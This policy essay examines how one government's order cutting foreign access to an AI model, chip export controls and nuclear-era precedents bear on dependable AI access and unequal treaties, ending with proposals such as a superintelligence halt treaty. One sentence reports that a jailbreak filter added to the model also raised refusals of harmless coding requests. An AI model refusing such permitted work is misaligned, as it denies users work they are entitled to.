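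Foreign customers also had reason to suspect other motives behind the June order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The order might have been a response to a real danger, a continuation of this quarrel, or both, and foreign customers had no way to tell which. When the government approved Fable 5 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the work had also served to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

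American users got access back first. On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, which Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" in a letter that Fortune (2026) describes. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users worldwide could use the model again the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also increased refusals of harmless coding requests.

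Anthropic also promised to give American officials earlier access to new models, warn them quickly of serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing. Its announcement mentions no promise by the government to give foreign customers notice, reasons or a hearing next time. The company called for lasting and transparent rules for the government's role in releases. It hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination, but so far the arrangement gives one government more influence over a model that many countries use.

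### How the allies reacted

The order applied to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). It also covered Australia and New Zealand. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. French Europe minister Benjamin Haddad said Europe could not remain an open market that depended on technology controlled elsewhere.

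Politicians outside government were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that others can cut off a dependent nation overnight. Al Carns, who had just resigned as a British defence minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* collects these reactions from Euronews.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so the direct harm was probably small. Few hospitals or banks can have come to rely on it, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. The same order would do far more damage after two years of use. Governments now have to allow for that risk when they estimate *r*, and some will rent less or build a substitute.

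### Chips, and a coalition that sells them

The United States had controlled chip exports for years before it restricted a model. Its policy towards China changed direction at least twice in 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved applications to sell some chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, as its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out. The conditions in the Federal Register text serve both security and commerce. For security, buyers must screen their customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and exporters must show that Chinese orders do not take manufacturing capacity from American ones. The last two conditions protect American supply and perhaps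 an American lead.

In November the United States tightened its controls. A Chinese company that could not import American chips could still rent them in a third country, and BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to close this gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with China. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit, and makes four main changes:

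- **Remote access.** Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes or similar restrictions.
- **New countries.** Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers. About 40 countries already faced this requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).
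- **Existing data centres.** Those that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) quotes the rule.
- **Models.** The government formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. This removed the general control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

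Foreign users of American models could still be cut off again, even with the general control on weights withdrawn. The June order showed that officials can restrict a named model with a single directive. With a published rule, customers at least know what to expect.

The limit for remote access equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs a realistic 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, 750 of them would perform 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days, less than a quarter of the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The rule therefore covers a good deal of work well below the frontier, though it exempts systems that recommend products and videos.

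More importantly, the rule depends on who owns the customer. A Chinese company cannot become exempt by passing a safety test, so the rule gives the company no reason to take one. The United States is entitled to refuse to strengthen a military rival, and a rule based on ownership may serve that purpose, but it should not count as a safety condition.

Third countries have a better complaint. The American government says the five new countries pose a higher than normal risk of chips reaching forbidden buyers. That may be true, but under the rule a Malaysian-owned data centre needs a licence while an American-owned one next door may not. Officials can supervise American companies more easily, which is a fair reason for the exception, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage. Commerce says it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, which could hurt exporters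 of furniture or palm oil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre abroad also needs new American permission if it starts using chips it already owns for restricted customers.

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a coalition that aims to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to models. Its first summit met in Washington on 12 December 2025, and India joined in February 2026 amid tensions with Washington over tariffs and energy (Roy, 2026, *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*). At the signing, Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs the initiative, said "no to weaponized dependency and no to blackmail" (IR Insider, 2026, *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Alliance to Secure AI and Chip*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the coalition offered trusted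 partners access to the full range of AI technology and had so far attached no licensing terms.

Pax Silica may reduce its members' dependence on China, but it hasn't stopped the United States from changing their terms of access by itself. On 25 June the coalition's members included the EU, Germany, Japan, Australia and Britain, and 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity that day, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The American order still barred those members' citizens from Fable 5 at the time. The November rule then imposed licence requirements on two other members, Singapore and, with an exception for approved entities, the United Arab Emirates.

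### What nuclear suppliers achieved

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that ran with heavy water from the United States. Seven supplier states began meeting in London the next year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on a list of goods that they would export only under inspection. In 1992 the group agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to states that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. The rules are not legally binding, and each member issues its own licences.

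In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that competition among suppliers is a key factor in how far and how fast nuclear weapons spread. When suppliers form a cartel, fewer countries can get what a weapons programme needs. If competition between great powers intensifies, she expects cooperation between suppliers to become harder and proliferation to accelerate. Supply is only part of the explanation, since many countries that could have built a bomb decided they didn't want one. Still, competition between suppliers poses a problem, because it helps dangerous technology spread even as it protects customers from control.

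This already affects AI. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June order could not keep the abilities in the Amazon report from foreigners, because a Chinese model had them too. An American cartel would lose much of its effect on safety if Chinese companies sold similar models without conditions. The United States and China would do better to agree on a few safety conditions that both attach to their sales, and to compete on price, quality and everything else. Customers could still choose between suppliers, but they could not avoid the conditions by switching.

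Buyers of nuclear technology have complained for decades that the suppliers wrote the terms without them. Many developing countries also object that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts trade with states that already accept inspection, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises them peaceful nuclear technology. The suppliers can reply that inspectors may discover misuse of enrichment equipment too late to stop it. They have a weaker answer to the complaint about favouritism. In September 2008, after strong American pressure, the group exempted India from the requirement to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. The exemption let India import reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons, even though it had never signed the treaty.

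In return, India said it would keep to its voluntary halt on tests, and it placed more of its civilian reactors under inspection. Defenders of the deal could say that this was better than leaving those reactors uninspected. But Pakistan, also a nuclear power outside the treaty, got no exemption, and states that had given up weapons to qualify for supply saw a more important customer qualify without doing so. A supplier group that can waive its rule for a favoured buyer has power over all other buyers, who can never be sure whether the rule or their relationship with the suppliers will decide their case.

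### A reserve for customers who lose their supplier

Countries that import nuclear reactors or fuel have good reason to worry about being cut off. After the 1979 revolution in Iran, Germany stopped building the reactor at Bushehr, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Iranian governments have since cited this to argue that Iran must enrich its own uranium. They may have had other reasons, but the cut-offs made the argument easier to believe.

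The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is an attempt to deal with this fear. The agency owns the uranium, which arrived in 2019 and could run one large reactor for about three years. A state can buy from the bank if it meets these conditions:

- A disruption has stopped its fuel supply, and it cannot buy replacement fuel commercially or from another government.
- It has an agreement that puts all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection.
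- The agency has found no diversion of declared material, and its board is not considering any problem with the state's compliance.
- It pays the market price in advance and uses the fuel only to generate power.

The agency's director general applies these conditions, so no single supplier can refuse the sale. A buyer doesn't have to give up its right to enrich uranium, which addresses a common fear among developing countries that a fuel bank would take that right from them. Russia keeps a separate reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, but because Russia owns and pays for it, the reserve is a weaker assurance for a state that fears Russia.

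No state is known to have drawn on the fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The bank can still reassure governments that never use it, but nobody has seen whether it would supply fuel in a political crisis, and the fuel would need a route out of a landlocked country. There is little evidence that the bank has persuaded any government to give up a planned enrichment plant. The ordinary fuel market works well, so few customers need the bank, and governments that want enrichment for military or political reasons have little interest in it.

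A similar reserve for AI would have to work much faster, because a rented model can stop within seconds, whereas a power reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings. A neutral body could keep computing power ready and hold a copy of each major model, which it would run for customers cut off for political reasons. But every extra copy of a frontier model is another target for thieves. And if the supplier had suspended the model because of a real flaw, the reserve would keep a dangerous product in use. Holding the previous version of each model might be safer, because testers and users would know it well by then.

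### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It combined trade restrictions with money for poorer countries. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from states outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. But a non-member that showed it met the same limits could trade like a member, so the restrictions depended on a state's conduct rather than on its membership.

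India and China stayed out of the treaty at first. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and they did not want to pay for new chemicals to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover poorer states' extra costs, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country eventually joined.

Seven developed countries, the donors, and seven developing countries, the recipients, govern the fund. If they can't agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority within each group. Donors therefore need the consent of most recipients to impose conditions on the money, and recipients need the consent of most donors to spend it. A developing country can also report that it can't meet its limits because the promised money or technology hasn't arrived. It then faces no compliance proceedings until the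 members have met to consider the matter.

The ozone treaty had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Substitutes for the chemicals soon became available, and their makers stood to profit from the change. Nobody needed the old chemicals to keep up with a military rival. India and China also had bargaining power, because their growing industries could have undone other countries' progress. Most middle powers cannot make a similar threat in AI. Those that host large data centres or make something essential to the chip supply chain have a stronger position and could ask for votes in a fund of this kind before they agree to enforce anyone's export rules.

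### Access in return for safety

Some AI proposals would combine supply and safety in one bargain. In his 2024 essay *Chips for Peace*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely and coordinate to stop states outside the agreement from undercutting it, which export controls on chips would help them do. The title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. The suppliers would have to accept safety rules themselves, so they would take on more obligations than they have under current American chip policy. But if the suppliers decide what counts as sharing, other states have no way to enforce the promise to share.

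Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, considers supply from the buyers' side. He wants a narrow binding treaty on loss of control and on biological, cyber and military misuse. It would cover only systems trained with very large amounts of compute whose abilities go well beyond those of earlier systems. He argues that most nations will reject even this unless the same bargain gives them access to AI, because otherwise the countries that already have the technology will seem to be keeping it from everyone else. He cites the nuclear bargain as both a model and a warning, since much of the Global South thinks that suppliers never delivered what they promised. He therefore argues that access must be "real, funded, and early".

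Stauffacher defines access as help in adapting open models, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for models that anyone may use. An open model is one whose developer publishes the weights. Once a government has downloaded them, no foreign order can take them away, so open models give the most complete protection against a cut-off. For the same reason, nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards. Open models suit hospitals, schools and tax offices, most of which don't need the most capable system. A government that wants frontier hacking skills to protect its power grid will still have to rely on access that a supplier can withdraw.

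### What would make the access dependable

An agreement can limit who may revoke a model, and on what grounds, when the model must stay revocable. It could list the permitted grounds and require the supplier to treat its own citizens the same way when the fault lies in the model. It could let the supplier suspend access immediately in an emergency, but make the suspension lapse after, say, ten days unless a panel that neither government controls confirms it. Under that rule, the June order would have lapsed on 22 June without the panel's approval.

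A panel would struggle with secret evidence, however. The American government might have intelligence about a planned attack that it would never show to foreigners. If it instead had to compensate foreign customers for a cut-off, using money already held by a neutral bank, it could keep that intelligence secret. In the earlier example, a cut-off costs the customer 30. A supplier facing a danger that could cost it 100 would still cut off supply and pay the 30, but it would not pay 30 to win a trade concession worth 8. A customer sure of compensation would also have little reason to grant the concession. Compensation thus removes much of the leverage while still allowing real emergency measures, though governments would need to agree beforehand on how to measure the loss.

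A contract with the AI company alone would not be enough to secure access, because the company must obey its own government. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that Europe secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. The threats would give Washington a reason to respect the contracts, but Europe could also use such threats for other purposes. A narrower agreement could allow retaliation only after a wrongful cut-off.

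India's experience shows how hard it is to get a firm promise of fuel. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel the Tarapur power station for thirty years. A 1978 American law then required buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and American deliveries ended within a few years. France took over the supply in 1982. In a new agreement negotiated with India in 2007, the United States promised to support a fuel reserve for the lifetime of India's reactors and to bring in other suppliers if deliveries failed. President George W. Bush later told Congress that these commitments were political and not legally binding. The reserve and the additional suppliers would protect India better than the promise itself, because neither depends entirely on what an American president decides.

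### What "sovereign AI" can do instead

Governments that doubt such promises often turn to "sovereign AI". Stauffacher separates three aims that the term covers: controlling computing infrastructure, training frontier models at home and setting national rules. A state can achieve one without the others, and each protects it from different risks.

| What a government has | If a foreign supplier cuts off its models | If foreign chip sales stop |
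|---|---|---|
| **A "sovereign" cloud run by a foreign company** | The models can stop, since the operator must obey its own government | Existing chips keep running if the operator stays |
| **Its own data centre with a rented model** | The model can stop | Existing chips keep running |
| **Its own data centre with an open model** | Nothing changes | The model runs until the chips wear out |
| **Its own frontier model** | Nothing changes | The model runs, but the next one may be late |

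Yew and colleagues cite earlier warnings that "sovereign" products can hide continued dependence on American companies while governments claim to be independent. Even the United Arab Emirates, a rich state that Mother Jones names among the countries pushing for sovereign AI, still needs American licences for its chips.

European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to build a frontier model. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and efficient computing. Röttger thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Fable 5. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that the French company Mistral has fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacks the data centres and power stations a new competitor would need. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks Europe needs several providers of its own, because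 commercial companies may stop publishing their models' weights.

Röttger is probably right about the next few years, but a state doesn't need a frontier model to reduce a supplier's power over it. In the earlier example, a fallback that cut the loss from 30 to 10 would let the government tolerate a 40 percent yearly risk of a cut-off instead of 13 percent, and any threat would be worth only a third as much to the supplier. An open model that a government has adapted and regularly tests on its own chips might be enough. Switzerland's Apertus, developed by two public universities with open weights and training data, is one such model. Building a fallback also doesn't add a competitor to the frontier race. Stauffacher warns that wanting to train frontier models at home can make governments less willing to accept safety limits.

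## Treaties that allow some states what they forbid to others

Some proposed treaties would let a few countries decide whether to train frontier models and take that choice away from the rest. Such a treaty would give those few more power over other countries than a supplier gains by attaching conditions to its sales. A customer can look for another supplier, but a state that has renounced a technology has to live with whatever the states that kept it decide to do. The main precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970.

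### What each side promised

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but must not give them to others or help others build them. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check its nuclear material. Nothing a state does after the 1967 date can change its category, so India, which tested its first device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

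The states without weapons received two main promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members that have the technology to help. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and names nobody to judge whether the negotiations are sincere. Article V promised cheap nuclear explosions for civilian jobs such as digging canals, but no member ever received one.

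The Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains that nobody could force the nuclear powers to disarm or force all other states to give up their right to build weapons. The bargain therefore had to serve the core interests of states without the bomb while tolerating the existing arsenals "at least temporarily".

This bargain was weak at first. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France and China did not join until 1992, and several states with active weapons programmes also stayed out for many years. The treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. States without nuclear weapons could have renewed it for a few years at a time and made each renewal depend on progress in disarmament.

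In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, without a vote, and so gave up the leverage they had from deciding whether to renew it. In return they got a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *A subtle call to greatness*, by Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, connects the tougher non-proliferation policy of those years with American dominance after the Cold War. States outside the treaty had been able to use the rivalry between two superpowers to evade pressure, which became harder once only one superpower was left.

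### How two rivals policed everyone else

Scholars have usually explained the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain that most states wanted or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two explanations in a game-theoretic model. In the model, most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied willingly, while the United States and the Soviet Union coerced the few that still wanted the bomb. This was feasible only because so few states needed to be coerced. For example, if 185 states had to renounce the bomb and the superpowers could coerce at most six, then at least 179 states, about 97 percent, would have to comply without coercion.

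Each superpower also needed the other's cooperation. The United States would have borne the burden of restraint and lost influence if it had pressed its allies to give up nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union armed its own. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and left certain other states worse off.

Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from the negotiations and from a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it. The reactions support the model's predictions, and they infer that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted. Coordinated reactions are good evidence that the superpowers worked together, but weaker evidence about how many states would otherwise have built a bomb, since cost, alliances and lack of interest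 also held governments back.

The model doesn't settle why the collusion began when it did. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. In their account, the superpowers changed their minds after France and China acquired the bomb and became more difficult allies. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a collection of reviews. He thinks the deeper cause was that each superpower could now destroy the other, so both wanted stability in Europe, and Moscow above all wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany.

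Nuti also objects that the superpowers did not enforce the rule evenly. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai showing that the Soviet Union worried about India's criticism of the treaty in the late 1960s because it might encourage West Germany to stay out. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany was no longer a concern and a nuclear India could help balance China, so the Soviet Union did not criticise the test. American policy towards Pakistan was similar. Hal Brands, another contributor, quotes President Carter's defence secretary as saying that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

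This criticism does not refute the collusion theory for the cases that both superpowers cared about. It also makes the regime look worse to weaker states. A state that wanted the bomb could not tell from the rules whether the superpowers would punish it, because that depended on what else they needed from it.

### Threats, bribes and the states left outside

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, asks how much the nuclear powers had to offer or threaten to get each state's signature. In his model, two neighbouring rivals each decide whether to build a bomb, which costs *c*. If only one builds one, that state gains *z* and its neighbour loses *z*, so *z* measures how bitter the rivalry is. If both build one, neither gains an advantage and each has spent *c*.

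The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* to a state that renounces the bomb and threaten a penalty *d* if it refuses. With an unarmed neighbour, the state gets *a* by joining and *z* − *c* − *d* by staying out and arming. It joins if

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

The condition is the same if the neighbour arms, because −*z* + *a* must then be at least −*c* − *d*.

Suppose a bomb costs 2 and the treaty's general terms, reward and penalty together, are worth 1. A state with a rivalry of 3 needs terms worth 1 to give up the bomb, so it signs. A state with a rivalry of 6 needs 4, so the nuclear powers must add 3 through a separate promise or threat. A state with a rivalry of 12 needs 10, which may be more than its signature is worth to the nuclear powers. They could offer every state terms worth 10, but the state with the mildest rivalry would then get 9 more than it needs.

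Verdier finds historical examples of all three situations. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly on the general terms. Many American and Soviet allies joined because a superpower already protected them. South Korea needed more persuasion in the 1970s, when it planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons. It dropped the plan after the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed.

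The model treats the nuclear powers as a single player, although the historians' evidence shows that they often did not act as one. It also omits the promise of disarmament. Verdier remarks in a footnote that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept that promise, and that this has caused trouble at every review conference.

### India's charge of "nuclear apartheid"

India objected to the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it was signed. At the Geneva disarmament talks in the 1960s, its delegate V. C. Trivedi argued that a fair treaty would stop the nuclear powers from making more weapons as well as stopping other states from starting. The UN General Assembly had adopted a similar principle in 1965, calling for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

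The phrase "nuclear apartheid" became famous through Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, who published *Against Nuclear Apartheid* in the journal *Foreign Affairs* a few months after India's weapons tests of May 1998. Singh argued that the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 had made the five powers' arsenals legitimate forever. He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made those countries safer. The nuclear powers and their allies enjoyed nuclear protection across the northern hemisphere, he wrote, while India bordered a nuclear-armed China and had no guarantee of protection from any country. He said India would accept disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone, but not a permanent ban that applied only to some countries.

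Verdier's model shows why Singh's security argument is strong, even though he was defending tests that his government had just carried out. Most states benefit from the treaty because it also disarms their neighbours. But the treaty let China keep the bomb it had tested in 1964, so joining would have disarmed India and not the rival it most feared, with which it had fought a war in 1962. India has, however, since won an exemption from nuclear suppliers' rules that other states must follow.

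The word "apartheid" suggests that race decided who could have the bomb. In a discussion published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, the historian Jayita Sarkar asks whether there was a "North-South dimension" to American fears, which were acute after the Chinese and Indian tests but not after the British and French ones. The question is fair, although Britain and France were also American allies. But Moscow's main target was West Germany, and the treaty restricts Sweden and Canada as much as Nigeria, while China is one of the privileged states. The charge more accurately describes a closed group of nuclear states that others cannot join through good behavior.

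### Testing the defence of an unequal treaty

Defenders of a two-class treaty usually say that the states with fewer rights are safer under it, that they chose to join, and that the inequality will end. The nuclear record supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

Safety is the best-supported reason for states to accept a treaty that lets others keep nuclear weapons. More than thirty states have looked into building these weapons, and nine have them today. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that his country could build a bomb quickly but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. By stopping both countries from building bombs, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made both safer without requiring any sacrifice from the nuclear powers.

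The treaty gives much less protection against the nuclear powers. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for a 1994 promise from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so Ukraine may never have had a usable deterrent, but the outcome is unlikely to have reassured other governments.

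Some states had more **choice** than others. Mexico could have refused with little consequence, while South Korea would have risked losing its reactor and perhaps its military protection. Gruber's reasoning shows that even a willing signature doesn't prove that a state had a real choice. But three states refused to sign and survived, so the pressure had limits, at least for countries with powerful friends or strong armies.

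The weakest part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is its promise that the exception for nuclear-armed states will end. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of this reduction came from agreements that Washington and Moscow made with each other for their own reasons. New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026. The other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could do nothing about it, because the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995 and they can no longer threaten to withhold renewal.

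Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet to review it about every five years. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, abandoned an eight-page final document because he saw no consensus. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that this was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed final document. According to diplomats, the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and wanted the conference to restore a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under inspection.

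Each side had a serious complaint. Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade and would not let inspectors into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025 (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). But the treaty offers no neutral place to settle the dispute, because serious breaches go to the UN Security Council, where all five nuclear-weapon states have a veto.

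Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each broke down over a single regional dispute, and he thinks review conferences should stop focusing on such disputes. This might produce more final documents, but not necessarily better ones. Geo News reports that negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, so even with agreement on Iran, the other members would have received a weaker text on disarmament. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over all the main parts of the bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

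### Two proposals for AI

The policy researcher Haydn Belfield proposed an "NPT for AI" in a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for frontier AI. States would regulate their frontier developers, and an international AI agency would certify that the regulation was good enough. A state without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Access would depend on a state's conduct, so a country could qualify by passing and enforcing a law, whereas India could do nothing to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the nuclear treaty.

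Who runs the agency matters because a chip producer that could delay a rival's certificate would have the same power as the supplier in the hypothetical access deal, even if an international body issued the certificate. The same paper also describes a possible project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training together. If no one else could train frontier models, certification would give other states safe chips but no way to reach the frontier, and there would again be a closed class of states.

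A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt this work, possibly for decades. Its main rules are:

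- **Training:** nobody may start a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips:** any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- **Research:** states ban work that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify.
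- **Outsiders:** states that do not join get no AI chips or equipment for making them. If one of them works towards superintelligence, members may impose sanctions and then use other means to disrupt the work.

The research ban is the most unusual of these rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a limit on compute alone would weaken quickly. After five years, a developer could match a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today with about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is below the level that needs any approval.

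| | Nuclear treaty | Belfield's chip agreement | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main rule** | Only five states may have nuclear weapons | Only states with certified regulation may import advanced chips | Nobody may build superintelligence |
| **What the leaders keep** | Their weapons | Their chip industry, and perhaps frontier training | Models they have already trained |
| **Can others join the leaders?** | No | Yes, by regulating well | Some may get a seat on the governing council |
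| **Who decides** | All members at reviews, the Security Council on breaches | An international agency | The United States and China at first |
| **When it ends** | No date | No date needed if certification is fair | When superintelligence is safe, on terms still open |

### Does a halt for everyone escape the charge?

The central ban in the MIRI draft applies to the United States and China on the same terms as to everyone else. Those two countries would give up the most, because they are the closest to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead. As a precedent for prohibiting a weapon early, they cite the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which also applies equally to all its parties.

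But the draft would stop only new training and let people keep using existing AI. A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP took a hundred times the compute the ceiling allows, and Schwab and colleagues found no middle-power developer that had trained one that large. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a newcomer could match such a model under the ceiling in a little over four years. The research ban would stop much of that improvement, so the gap would last as long as the halt and unintentionally entrench the leaders' dominance.

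Deleting the larger models would be a poor remedy, because people use them for valuable work and no inspector could be sure of finding every copy. It would be fairer to give all members access to them on equal terms for as long as the halt lasts. The draft already mentions access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join, but this is much weaker than a right because the leaders can withdraw it.

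The greater inequality is in who governs the agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council and could admit others with "significant power or specific leverage" over AI. Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say in changing the agreement so that it can adapt quickly. That speed is needed because a single discovery in AI research could make a threshold useless within months. But if the thresholds can change after the agreement begins, Brazil's obligations could change without Brazil having a vote. The council would presumably also have the most influence over when the halt ends, and whichever states were ready to train on that day would start ahead.

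Whether a weaker state should accept such a treaty depends largely on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. Suppose a government values its country's future at 100, thinks an unrestrained race has a 10 percent chance of ending it, and expects a halt to reduce that chance to 2 percent. The halt is worth 8. If lost growth and political pressure under a council of two take away 3, the country still gains 5 by joining. A government that puts the danger at 1 percent and expects the halt to cut it to 0.2 percent would gain 0.8 and lose 3, so it would refuse. If a fairer council took away only 1, the first government would gain 7, so its willingness to sign the unfair version doesn't justify that version when a fairer one would work.

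The nuclear treaty survived when India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, but the halt could fail if even one state stayed outside it. Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence in the hands of an outsider to a mass nuclear exchange, so their agreement cannot exclude a few determined states, as the nuclear powers did in Verdier's account. It would have to offer those states enough to persuade them to join, or else coerce them. Some of them have nuclear weapons, which makes coercion dangerous and is a practical reason to offer terms that nearly every government would accept freely.

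### Would Washington and Beijing rule together?

If the United States and China reached such an agreement, they could enforce it against other states much as Washington and Moscow enforced the nuclear one. The result could be joint US–Chinese dominance. President Trump's promise in November 2026 of guardrails by "the two of us" made some version of this easier to imagine, but there is little sign of it yet.

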